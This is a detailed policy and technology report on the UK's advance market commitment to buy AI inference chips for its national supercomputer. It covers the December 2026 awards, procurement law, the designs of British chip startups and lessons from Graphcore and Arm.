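The government has agreed to take the risk of buying unproven chips for one machine, the new national AI supercomputer. In December 2026 it awarded the first £146.8m of the machine's £400m chip budget to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, through an advance market commitment (AMC). The UK government defines an AMC as a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet commercially developed if it meets a technical specification agreed beforehand.

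### Paying for research or paying for results

Governments usually support new technology with grants, which economists call "push" funding. The funder picks a project, pays the researchers while they work, and loses the money if the project fails. It also knows less than the applicants about the project's chances, and applicants have good reason to sound optimistic. With an advance market commitment (AMC), a form of "pull" funding, the buyer pays only for a working product. Companies that doubt their own designs are less likely to come forward, and if every company fails, the public keeps its money.

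The drawback of pull funding is that the developer needs money years before the buyer pays. It has to raise that money from investors, who will only provide it if they believe the buyer will keep its promise.

Economists first proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) for vaccines, where buyers are strongly tempted to break their promises. Suppose a company spends $500m developing a vaccine that costs $2 a dose to make. Once the vaccine exists, a government or charity can refuse to pay much more than $2, and the company never recovers the $500m. A company that expects this will not develop the vaccine. A binding contract prevents this by fixing a higher price in advance.

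AI chips have a different problem, which is that plenty of companies want them and pay high prices, but few will risk buying from an unknown supplier. Customers want to see that someone else already uses the product, and investors also look for existing customers. Ordinary public contracts are little help because, as Eastern Eye noted, the large ones often require a turnover, cash reserves or track record that a startup lacks.

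A government order can get a company out of this trap, but it can't pay for the chip. The whole December award, which three companies are sharing, would pay for the design and manufacture of about one leading-edge chip, based on the Council for Science and Technology's cost figures.

The startup also has to pay for fulfilling the order out of the award. Suppose an order is worth £50m and would cost £20m to fulfil, leaving £30m. If the chip has a 50% chance of working, the order is worth about £15m to investors, before allowing for the wait. That is a small part of what the chip costs to develop, so most of the benefit has to come from later customers. In its plan, the UK government expects much of the value to come from sales to the largest data centres, in Britain and abroad, after the public supercomputer has shown that the hardware works.

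### What happened with vaccines

The best-known AMC began in 2009 and paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn, including $485m from Britain. Britain had therefore helped to fund an AMC long before the chip scheme, which techUK called the first of its kind for the UK.

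The donors wanted companies to build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries with 200m doses a year. Each company got a share of the $1.5bn in proportion to how much of that target it promised to supply. A company that promised 30m doses a year for ten years was entitled to 15%, or $225m. It received $7 a dose, half of it from the donors' fund, for roughly the first fifth of its doses. This higher price helped to pay for the factory, and in return the company agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for the rest.

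Any company could join if its vaccine met the specification. The vaccine had to cover strains responsible for at least 60% of severe pneumococcal disease in the region where it would be used, including three named strains. Pfizer and GSK signed up in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India followed in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine.

By 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped to develop the idea of AMCs, and two colleagues estimated that the vaccines had saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccines, which had no AMC.

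This is good evidence that an AMC can get a product to people sooner, but much weaker evidence that it can get a new one developed, because Pfizer and GSK had nearly finished developing their vaccines for rich countries before the contracts began. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid the two companies for vaccines they would have made anyway.

### Why chips are harder

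A chip that arrives late may be worth very little. Nvidia brings out a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so a design that beats everything on sale in 2026 could be ordinary by 2028. Delay matters less for vaccines because diseases change slowly, and a vaccine that arrives three years behind schedule protects the next group of children as well as it would have protected the last.

Unlike the poor countries that had no affordable alternative to the pneumococcal vaccines, AIRR could buy established GPUs instead. A British startup has to offer researchers something better than those GPUs, and its rivals will keep improving theirs while it develops its chip.

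Deciding how much to buy is also much harder than it was for the vaccine donors, who could estimate doses from the number of births. Nobody can calculate how many new inference chips British researchers need, and the £150m that ministers chose is a budget, not an estimate of demand. The government has not announced anything like the vaccine programme's long-term price cap either, so if one of the three companies succeeds, the public will have helped it but will have no claim to cheaper chips.

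The US government's purchases of early integrated circuits are a closer precedent, though they were not a formal AMC. Its missile and space programmes bought the chips in the early 1960s, when hardly anyone else could afford them. According to figures collected by the economist John Tilton, the government bought the entire American output in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the average price was a little over $2, and private customers were buying nearly two-thirds of the chips.

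That is roughly what British ministers hope will happen, but the American government was at first the only buyer, and it needed chips small and light enough for a missile. The December award is worth about $200m, which is 0.04% of the $500bn or more that the Council for Science and Technology expects the world to spend on AI chips in 2030. An order this size can give a company a reference customer, but it can't bring down the cost of a technology the way American military spending did.

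### How the promise grew

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Ministers promise up to £100m |
| 8 June 2026 | The AI Hardware Plan raises this to £150m, to be awarded "this summer", and adds a later £250m purchase |
| 29 July 2026 | DSIT still expects to make the award in the summer |
| 6 December 2026 | The government announces contracts worth £146.8m |
| Early 2028 | The first new hardware is due to go live |
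| 2029–30 financial year | The full supercomputer is due, with hardware from the £250m purchase |

In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) wrote that the government would spend up to £100m on high-performance AI chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. That condition and the words "up to" made the original promise a statement of intent, which the government could have dropped without breaking a contract. The vaccine donors, by contrast, signed legal agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed the money.

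Investors therefore had to trust ministers for a year. This was a risk because, between the June plan and the December award, Britain changed prime minister and a new department took over AIRR, though the promise remained in place.

Smyth and Heikkilä (2025) reported in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that Kendall admitted at the time that £100m sounded small, and that the government had modelled the scheme on its purchases of Covid vaccines. Those purchases worked differently from the 2009 commitment. In 2020, ministers signed contracts with particular companies before trials had finished, and paid some of the money upfront knowing they might not get it back.

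The chip scheme has ended up closer to the Covid model than to the pneumococcal fund. That fund was open for a decade to any company with a suitable vaccine, so the Serum Institute could join ten years after Pfizer. DSIT ran a single round, and the government has divided almost all of the money among three suppliers. A startup that produces a better chip in 2027 will have to wait for the £250m purchase.

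The supercomputer's designers need to know early which machines are coming so that they can provide the right power, cooling and software. But choosing suppliers early brings back a weakness of grants, because officials have to judge which unfinished design is most likely to work. In its report on a June industry event, techUK (2026) said that government lacks the technical depth to choose between hardware architectures, and that industry needs to supply the expertise.

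### What counts as a better chip?

In June 2026 the UK government promised to buy from companies whose hardware "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". It has not said in its main announcements what score a chip must reach, or on which test.

The details matter because a chip can be better in several ways. It might answer each user faster, serve more users at once, use less electricity or cost less for the same work. Designers often have to trade one of these for another. Results also depend on the AI model, so a company could tune its chip for a known benchmark and still disappoint researchers who use different models. A tougher test would set a minimum response speed, measure the total cost of running several models at that speed, and keep some of the models secret until testing begins.

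The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the best hardware in 2026, a supplier could meet the standard in 2028 with a machine that is already behind its competitors. If it refers to the best hardware at the time of delivery, the supplier has to meet a standard that isn't known yet. The second reading would protect the public better but make the contract less valuable to investors.

The payment terms are unclear too. The November letter, the June press release, the July notice to potential hosts and the press reports of the awards give no price per machine, payment schedule or penalty for late delivery. This makes it hard to tell how much of the risk the public is carrying.

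If the government pays only for machines that pass their tests, a failure would cause delays but lose it little money. The companies would have to finance manufacturing themselves, probably by borrowing against the contract or selling more shares. Paying in stages before delivery would make production easier for them to finance, but the public could lose whatever had been paid if a chip failed. The Treasury's spending rules treat payment in advance as an exception that needs its own value-for-money case, though they allow payments as a supplier completes agreed stages of the work. Some early payment would be reasonable for small companies, but it would make the scheme partly a research grant.

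### Is it "buying British"?

The hardware plan does not require the government to buy its chips from UK-based companies, as Raconteur pointed out. Ministers have nonetheless usually described the AMC as a way to help British companies. Narayan's letter presented it as support for UK startups, and in December the Cabinet Office listed the contracts under the heading "Buying British".

Such a requirement would have been difficult to include. The Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most public purchasing since February 2025, generally requires public bodies to treat suppliers equally. It also forbids them to discriminate against suppliers from countries that have a procurement agreement with Britain. The most important such agreement is the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Members open many of their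 larger public contracts to each other's companies and promise not to treat a locally established company worse because it has foreign owners.

The same agreement, the GPA, also covers DSIT's other AI contracts. For example, a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists the GPA as applying to a £10.5m contract for a Centre for AI Measurement, which DSIT awarded directly to its chosen supplier.

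The law does allow some exceptions:

- **Small contracts.** Public bodies can reserve these for British suppliers, but for central government the limit on goods is only around £135,000.
- **Research and development services.** These contracts can fall outside the Act. DSIT used this exemption to commission AI tutoring tools, according to a notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts. It covers services, so it does not obviously extend to buying finished servers.
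- **Prototypes.** A public body can choose a supplier without a competition when it buys a prototype or another new product developed at its request. The GPA allows a limited production run to test such a product, but not larger-scale production to make it commercially viable or recover its development costs.
- **National security.** A government can favour domestic suppliers where its essential security interests require it. That is easier to argue for a military system than for a supercomputer open to universities and startups.

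It is unclear whether DSIT relied on any of these. The prototype exception looks like the best fit for a first batch of unproven machines, but the companies were already developing their chips before the government offered to buy them. The government also wants the purchase to make their products commercially viable, a purpose the GPA excludes from this exception.

Sovereign AI has been able to limit its separate £100m procurement scheme to UK-registered startups and other small companies that are building AI capabilities in Britain. Eastern Eye gives the scheme's full name as the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which suggests that it uses the research exemption. UK-registered companies are not necessarily British-owned, since a foreign company can register a subsidiary in the UK.

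A department can also help British bidders without excluding anyone. By asking for novel inference chips, DSIT chose a field in which Britain has several promising startups. Central government also normally gives at least 10% of the marks in a large competition to social value, which includes jobs and training. A foreign company can promise British jobs too, but a company that already employs engineers in London or Bristol will find it easier. The announcement of the winners mentioned graduate schemes, apprenticeships and placements for T-levels (technical qualifications for 16- to 19-year-olds), which companies often offer to earn social value marks.

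All three winners are British, so "buying British" accurately describes the result. Without knowing who else bid, it is impossible to tell whether they beat strong foreign competitors or had few to beat. Some of the money will probably go abroad to pay for manufacturing.

### The December awards

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, announced the contracts on Sunday 6 December, well after the summer deadline. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) puts their total value at £146.8m. All three companies make hardware for inference. Fractile and OLIX design chips, and Lumai builds servers that do some of their calculations with light.

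The government has not disclosed how much of the £146.8m each of the three companies will get, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). The announcement also gave no delivery timetable, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The best available date is from DSIT's July notice, in which the department expects the AMC hardware to go live in early 2028 as part of the supercomputer's first phase.

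That leaves the companies little more than a year. Total Telecom reported that Fractile was aiming to have its chip made in the second half of 2026. First versions of a chip often contain faults, and fixing one can mean waiting months for the factory to make a new version. The company then has to build the chips into servers, make the software reliable and install everything at a site that DSIT was still looking for in August. Early 2028 is possible if nearly all of this goes well.

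The government forecasts that the contracts will create 450 jobs, but the contracts alone are unlikely to support that many. At the British industry's average yearly revenue per employee, £146.8m would support 450 people for six months. The forecast may still come true, because startups can employ more people for each pound of sales when investors cover their losses, but it would then depend mostly on private investment and later customers.

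Private investors had already put far more into two of the winners, OLIX and Fractile. The UK Government announced on 30 July that its Sovereign AI Fund had joined an investment round of at least £100m or $100m in OLIX. Fractile raised more than £500m in November, according to Business Quarter. That is over three times the value of all the December contracts.

This makes it hard to argue that Fractile needed a first customer to raise money. The government had been promising to buy such chips for a year, so investors may have expected Fractile to win a contract, and this could have encouraged them to invest. But they were clearly betting on a much larger market than AIRR. For Fractile, the chance to prove its hardware in a public supercomputer is probably worth more than the payment. The money could matter more to Lumai, which has not raised money on that scale. When ministers first announced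 the scheme, Lumai welcomed it in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) as a way to speed up investment as well as development.

The government is now both an investor in and a customer of OLIX and Fractile. Its investment in Fractile, made alongside the British Business Bank, became public on 11 November, less than four weeks before the contract (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Unlike the vaccine donors, taxpayers will share in the profits through these investments if the purchases help the companies succeed.

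It also creates a conflict of interest. If a chip narrowly misses its target, officials who reject it will lower the value of the government's shares and embarrass the ministers who chose the company. There is no sign that this affected the awards, and an independent committee chooses Sovereign AI's investments. The simplest safeguard would be for an outside body to test the hardware and publish the results, including any failures.

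### What is left of the £400m

After the December awards, £253.2m of the £400m remains. Of this, £250m is for the second purchase. The other £3.2m is the difference between the £150m budget and the value of the contracts. EconoTimes reported that official documents do not explain this difference.

The second purchase is for "additional specialised hardware" for the supercomputer's second phase, which is due to go live in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT did not give a date for the competition in its July notice. It also described the hardware it wants more broadly than it did for the AMC, which was limited to novel inference hardware. An established company with a specialised chip could compete for the £250m, and under the GPA that company could be American.

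The later date should help the government to buy well. If the first machines start work in early 2028, officials could have several months of results from real research before they have to choose suppliers for the second phase. They could buy more of what worked and drop the rest, and companies that missed out in 2026 would have another chance. But the second phase has a deadline, so if the first machines are a year late, the government may have to spend the £250m before it knows whether what it bought with the £146.8m is useful.

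## What are the British chip firms building, and how is it tested?

Five British companies with government support are trying to make inference faster or cheaper. Three of them, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won the December contracts. The other two are Oriole Networks, which uses light to connect chips, and Callosum, which writes software that divides work among different kinds of chip. Lumai is probably the furthest along, with a server that customers can already try. None of the five appears to have published independent test results, so nearly all the performance figures come from the companies.

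### Why inference leaves room for new chips

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, or weights, from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has about 70GB of weights. Nvidia's B200 can read 8TB a second from memory, so it can read all the weights about 114 times a second, which limits a single user to about 114 tokens a second.

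The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every parameter, so 114 tokens a second need 16 trillion operations a second. A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion at this precision. With one user, more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle while it waits for data from memory.

Cloud companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it to compute every user's next token. With 64 users, the same 114 readings a second would produce about 7,300 tokens a second in total.

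In practice the gain is smaller, because the model also needs a working memory of each conversation, called a cache. The chip has to read the cache for every token and generally can't share it between users. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 10,000-token conversation has a cache of about 1.6GB at one byte per value. Sixty-four such conversations add 105GB to the 70GB of weights, so the chip has to read 175GB to generate one token for each user. Each user's speed falls to about 46 tokens a second, and the combined speed to about 2,900.

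Operators must therefore choose between fast answers and cheap ones. A chip with much faster memory could give each user quicker answers at the same cost, or serve more users at the same speed. Faster memory has become more valuable because models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 46 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take more than three and a half minutes.

Engineers call reading the user's prompt prefill and writing the answer decode. In prefill, the model has the whole prompt from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight thousands of times after fetching it. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, and faster memory helps much less than in decode. According to Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026), the largest data centre companies and leading AI laboratories increasingly run the two stages on separate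 machines, because hardware that does both has to compromise.

A startup can therefore design a chip for one of these jobs without matching everything a GPU does. But in December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an American company that designs chips for fast inference, so British startups will have to compete with specialised products as well as GPUs.

| Company | What it is building | Stage in December 2026 |
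|---|---|---|
| Fractile | Inference chips with memory stacked on the processor | Prototypes; first commercial chip due in 2027 |
| OLIX | A family of chips for different parts of inference | In development |
| Lumai | Servers that multiply numbers with light | First server available for evaluation |
| Oriole Networks | An optical network for AI chips | Trial with AMD; wider rollout planned for 2027 |
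| Callosum | Software that divides work among different chips | Trial at the Scaling Inference Lab |

### Fractile: memory on top of the processor

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The data enters through the processor's edges, which limits the number of connections. Fractile stacks the memory on top of the processor, so the connections can cover its whole surface.

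Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026) describes Fractile's memory as DRAM, the same type that HBM uses. Some rival designs use SRAM, which is faster but takes up much more space. Groq's first chip held only 230MB of SRAM, so a 70GB model needed about 300 chips. Fractile hopes to get far more bandwidth than HBM while still fitting the largest models and long conversations in memory.

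Accounts of Fractile's design differ. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic与Fractile达成初步供应合同，后者寻求65亿美元估值* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, called it "analogue in-memory computing", in which the memory does some of the calculation. By November, Evertiq and Stanciuc (2026), in *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*, were both describing stacked memory. Either Fractile has changed its design or the August description was wrong.

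Fractile claims its chips will run models up to 25 times faster than existing hardware at a tenth of the cost (Hart, 2026, *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch*). For the 70-billion-parameter model, going 25 times faster than 114 tokens a second would mean about 2,850 tokens a second for one user, which would need 200TB a second of memory bandwidth. Fractile could spread that across several chips, but several GPUs sharing a model can also go well beyond 114 tokens a second. The claim therefore depends heavily on how many chips of each kind are compared and how many users they serve.

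Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026) reported that Fractile still had no production chips in mid-November. According to HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), the company plans to launch its first in 2027 and increase production in the second half of that year.

The best outside evidence for Fractile's design is that an AI company wants to buy it. In August, *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Fractile had agreed to supply Anthropic. IT之家 put the deal at about $250m, with deliveries from 2027, and described it as preliminary. Anthropic's engineers have probably seen more of Fractile's test data than the public has, but a preliminary agreement is weaker evidence than continued use after delivery would be.

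Heat is likely to be the hardest engineering problem. DRAM stores data as tiny electric charges, which leak faster when the memory is hot, and Fractile is placing the DRAM against the part of the chip that produces the most heat. Stacking also makes manufacturing riskier, because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

Fractile also has to persuade people to use its software. Developers have spent almost two decades writing and tuning programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A new chip needs its own compiler, which translates a model into instructions the chip can run, and tuned code for the most common calculations. The Cabinet Office says Fractile is working on software and machine learning research as well as chips. A large AI laboratory can afford to adapt a few popular models to a cheaper chip. Academic researchers, who often write unusual code and have nobody to convert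 it for them, may find the switch much harder.

### OLIX: a different chip for each part of the job

OLIX has given the public much less to assess. In July, the UK Government described OLIX's product as a family of inference chips, each specialised in one part of an AI model's work, that pass the work along like a factory production line. The government said this could make AI cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient, but its announcement gave no performance figures or date for a working chip.

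Dividing the work between different chips makes sense because prefill and decode need different hardware. A designer could also split decode, because reading each user's cache depends mainly on memory, while multiplying by the weights becomes more efficient as more users share them. OLIX could give each task a chip with the right balance of memory and arithmetic, though the government did not specify how the company divides the work.

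When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the slower stage limits the speed of the whole system. Summarising a long report takes a lot of prefill and little decode, while writing a short story takes the opposite. If OLIX's customers buy the wrong mix of chips, or their users' habits change, some of the hardware will stand idle. A general-purpose GPU can switch between the two jobs, even if it does neither as well.

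The chips also have to pass data to each other quickly. Sending the 1.6GB cache from a 10,000-token prompt takes about 16 milliseconds over a 100GB-per-second link, a delay few users would notice. Splitting decode across chips is harder, because they may have to exchange data at every layer of the model for every token. OLIX will need very good connections between its chips and software that hides the complexity from customers.

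### Lumai: multiplying with light

Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, is building a processor that represents numbers as the brightness of beams of light. In this kind of lens-based optical processor, a beam passes through a grid whose cells let through different fractions of its light. The beam's brightness is one number and the fraction is another, so the light that emerges from a cell represents their product. A lens then gathers many beams onto a detector, which adds up their brightness.

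The calculation happens as the light travels and uses very little energy. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives the largest grid as 2,048 by 2,048, so a single pass can do about 4.2 million multiplications.

The rest of the computer is still electronic, so Lumai's server has to convert digital numbers into light and the results back into digital numbers, which takes time and energy. A full-sized pass needs 2,048 conversions on the way in and about as many on the way out, so each conversion supports roughly 1,000 multiplications. Lumai says this wide interface spreads the time and energy of conversion across many multiplications.

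It also has to load the weights into the grid. Setting 4.2 million weights is worthwhile if thousands of tokens then pass through, as they do when the model processes a long prompt, but wasteful for a single token. This is probably one reason Lumai recommends its servers for prefill and ordinary chips for decode.

Precision is another difficulty. Light sources fluctuate and detectors pick up noise, so an optical processor can't distinguish small differences in brightness. Lumai says its precision is equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, which allow 16 or 256 different values. Many models work well with weights rounded this much, but digital chips usually keep more precision when they add up the results. Lumai adapts the rounding to the limits of its optics. A fair test would measure speed and check that the model's answers are still as good.

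Lumai's boldest claims are that its technology uses 90% less power than GPUs, runs 50 times faster and has a tenth of the total cost. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* repeated these claims in November, but Lumai's own website attributes the 50-fold speedup to future products. Lumai also advertises up to 100 trillion operations a second per watt for its next servers, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra. If Lumai reaches that figure, the servers would be about 20 times as efficient as a B200 chip at 8-bit precision.

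However, making prefill more efficient does not reduce the energy used by decode. If prefill used half of a system's electricity and Lumai cut that half by 90%, the total would fall by only 45%. Lumai also claims that pairing its servers with silicon chips for decode makes each inference at least 16 times more energy-efficient than using silicon alone. Even if Lumai's servers used no energy, prefill would have to account for about 94% of the original electricity, unless the decode chips were also much more efficient than the ones they replaced. Prefill's share might be that high for very long prompts with short answers, but this is unlikely for an ordinary chatbot.

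In April 2026 Lumai launched Iris Nova, a server that runs Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in real time. This shows that the optics, electronics and software can work together on models of a useful size. The launch announcement did not give tokens per second, measured power use or accuracy scores, so it is weak evidence that the server beats a GPU. Data centre companies and researchers can evaluate Nova now, and Lumai's government contract is for Iris servers, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

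Lightmatter, an American firm that has also worked on optical computing, has been more cautious about when the technology will matter. Its *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presented the firm's own optical processor as a possible later step and described connecting millions of chips as the problem to solve today. Lightmatter sells products that connect chips, so it has a commercial reason to take this view.

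### Oriole and Callosum: getting many chips to work together

Oriole Networks, founded in 2023 by researchers from University College London, is also working on connections between chips. Large models often need several chips, which have to combine their partial results. If a model has 80 layers and the chips exchange data twice in each, every token requires 160 exchanges. To produce 1,000 tokens a second for one user, the chips have one millisecond per token for both computation and communication. If each exchange took five millionths of a second, communication would use 80% of that time.

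Data centres already send data between machines as light through optical fibre, but each conventional switch converts the light into an electrical signal to read where the data is going, then converts it back. Oriole explained in IEEE ComSoc's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* that it wants to remove all the electrical switches. Its network sets up a direct path for light between two chips' connections and can change it within nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

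This should save time and electricity, but it makes the network harder to control. An electrical switch can briefly hold data if two machines send to the same place at once. Light is very hard to store, so an optical network has to schedule its paths in advance and keep all the machines closely synchronised. The software that AI developers use to move data between chips must also work with that schedule.

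Oriole is testing its network with AMD's Instinct GPUs and EPYC processors at the Scaling Inference Lab. The two companies had worked together for more than a year when Oriole announced the trial in June. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AMD is helping to find out whether the network is fast enough for inference. Working with a major GPU company gives Oriole's product a realistic test, but the June announcement described a future deployment. Oriole promised the "lowest possible latency" but gave no figure. The UK government expects a wider rollout in 2027.

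Oriole's competitors already operate on a large scale. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reported in November that the cloud company Lambda was using Nvidia's new optical equipment to link more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. Nvidia's switches still process data electronically, but they save power by converting it to and from light right beside the switch chip. Oriole's approach is more radical, so it will need to save enough time or electricity to justify the risk of using it.

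Callosum is developing software to assign each piece of work to the most suitable hardware when a customer combines several kinds in one machine, such as GPUs, Fractile chips and Lumai servers. For example, the software might send a long prompt to hardware that is good at arithmetic and then pass the result to a chip with fast memory.

This is harder than finding the fastest chip for each task, because the software also has to allow for data transfer time, predict how busy each chip will be, and convert between the number formats that different chips use. It also relies on every manufacturer's compiler working properly. Callosum's main trial is at the Scaling Inference Lab, and neither the company nor the lab appears to have published a measured gain from it. The software could be very useful to AIRR, because DSIT wants the new supercomputer to have software that coordinates its different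 chips.

### What the Scaling Inference Lab measures

The Scaling Inference Lab builds complete racks, which are cabinets of connected servers, and runs AI models on them in real data centre conditions. It exists because a component that performs well by itself may make little difference to a complete system. For example, a faster chip may have to wait for the network, or need so much cooling that it saves no electricity.

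Each rack contains one unproven technology. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* web page, this should let the lab compare the whole system's performance with existing commercial products. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement or a failure. A startup also doesn't have to build its own servers, network and cooling just to show that its component works.

The lab has chosen a technology and a partner for each of its first four systems, which it calls clusters:

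| Cluster | Partner | What the lab wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Whether cheaper and older GPUs can run large models efficiently together |
| 2 | Callosum | Whether software can divide work well among different kinds of chip |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Whether fast optical switching removes delays between chips |
| 4 | Lumai | Whether optical computing reduces the cost and power of inference |

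The first cluster needs no new chips. It uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a different group of the model's layers and passes the work from one GPU to the next. SemiAnalysis' *Pipeline parallelism* explains that the GPUs exchange much less data this way than if they split every layer between them, so they can use slower connections. With only one request, all but one of the GPUs are idle at any moment, so the method works well for a busy service but does little to speed up an individual answer. If the cluster succeeds, old GPUs would remain useful for longer, which could hurt the chip startups.

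In February, CommonAI (2026), the not-for-profit organisation that runs the lab, announced a £16m grant, the first part of ARIA's £50m for the lab. On 8 December, ministers raised the hardware plan's contribution from £20m to £25m, bringing the total to £75m. ARIA pays for assembling and testing the systems, and the partners must match this with their own money or technical work.

The lab is part of ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, which began in 2024 with 12 research projects and the aim of making large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. Commercial hardware has improved quickly since then. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), a September article about the programme, says the agency now keeps updating the commercial systems it uses for comparison. ARIA plans to build a new experimental rack every six months.

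### Are there any results?

The Cabinet Office said on 8 December that the lab is "already running real workloads on British hardware", but it did not name the hardware or give any measurements. ARIA does not appear to have published results from any of the four clusters, although CommonAI promised "open benchmarks" when the lab began.

David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's system the most mature optical computing platform the agency had evaluated. He was comparing it with systems from other optical companies, which have mostly built laboratory demonstrations, not with the GPUs a customer might buy instead.

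A useful result would show how the system performs at several speeds, because operators can nearly always get more total output by making each user wait longer. *AA-AgentPerf*, an independent benchmark from Artificial Analysis, plots a system's total output per megawatt against the speed of its answers. It replays real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, including the pauses while they used other software. The benchmark is open to hardware companies, so British firms could submit their systems without waiting for the lab. The lab could also publish the same kind of measurements for its racks.

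Ministers have also promised £9.8m for the AIRR Foundry, a specialist supercomputer at Durham University. British companies will be able to use it to show potential customers and investors how their hardware runs real AI workloads. The lab and the Foundry overlap, but the lab is better suited to finding out whether a new technology works, and the Foundry to helping a company sell it. The December announcement did not give an opening date. The budget is enough for a modest demonstration machine, but too small for one that could show how a chip performs across a very large data centre.

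Neither Fractile nor OLIX is a partner in the lab's first four clusters. They may test their chips at the Foundry or in a later cluster. Otherwise, the first public test of either company's hardware could come in early 2028, when it is due to start running in the new supercomputer.

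## Can public money keep chip companies in Britain?

Public money can help a chip company grow in Britain, but it gives the government little say over who buys the company. The stakes ministers are buying are too small to block a sale, and a supply contract does not stop shareholders from accepting an offer. Ministers can legally block a takeover only on national security grounds.

Arm, Alphawave and Graphcore are the usual examples of what Britain has lost, though it lost something different each time. Japan's SoftBank bought Arm for £24bn in 2016, then listed it in New York in 2023 at a value of about $55bn, keeping about 90% of the shares. London missed out on a major listing, but Arm's headquarters stayed in Cambridge.

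SoftBank made legally binding promises in 2016 to keep Arm's headquarters in Britain and double the company's workforce there within five years. In March 2022, six months after those promises expired, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

Alphawave designs technology that moves data quickly between chips. It started in Toronto, later moved its headquarters to London, and listed there in 2021 at 410p a share. Qualcomm bought it four years later for 183p a share. The London listing did not prevent the takeover, and the fall in the share price made the company cheaper to buy.

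### What went wrong at Graphcore

Graphcore is the closest precedent for Fractile and OLIX because it also set out to sell an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in Bristol in 2016, and investors valued it at $2.8bn in 2020. In 2022 it had sales of $2.7m and a pre-tax loss of $204.6m, according to the data centre publication DCD.

SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 without disclosing the price. The BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm* reported a figure of $500m, which Toon called inaccurate, while SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a Bloomberg report of about $600m. Both figures are below the nearly $700m that investors had put in. According to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024), employees with ordinary shares got nothing.

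Toon blamed a lack of capital. He told reporters that Graphcore had about 500 people and was competing with companies that had tens of thousands. In TechCrunch's *SoftBank acquires UK AI chipmaker Graphcore* (2024), he said the scale of the market had surprised him most, and that customers now wanted systems of 100,000 connected processors.

Former employees told Sifted that Graphcore had also made poor commercial and technical decisions. Knowles had designed its chips to be very different from GPUs, and developers did not want to spend time converting their models to run on them. The company responded by offering the chips through its own cloud service, which needed even more capital. It also lost a major deal with Microsoft, and American export rules forced it out of China.

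Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm, wrote off its whole stake in Graphcore in 2023. According to Startups Magazine, other investors had pressed the company to consider moving to the United States for American chip subsidies.

The British government could have become a Graphcore customer. In March 2023, after ministers had promised £900m for public supercomputers, Graphcore's Nigel Toon asked them to reserve a large share for British suppliers in his *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute* (2023). He offered up to 3,000 processors already installed in a south Wales data centre, and warned that Nvidia would otherwise get most of the money. The government refused to reserve the funds, according to Computing's *UK AI chipmaker seeks buyer, report*. Isambard-AI, which ministers announced later that year, uses Nvidia chips.

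A British order would have helped Graphcore, but probably not enough. A tenth of the £900m would have been worth about $110m, or 40 times Graphcore's sales in 2022, but it would have covered only about half of that year's loss, before the cost of supplying the machines. Graphcore already had early customers. Microsoft received its first chip in 2018, and Toon's letter listed public laboratories in the United States, Germany and South Korea that used its systems. Few customers went on to place large orders, and one more public laboratory might not have changed that.

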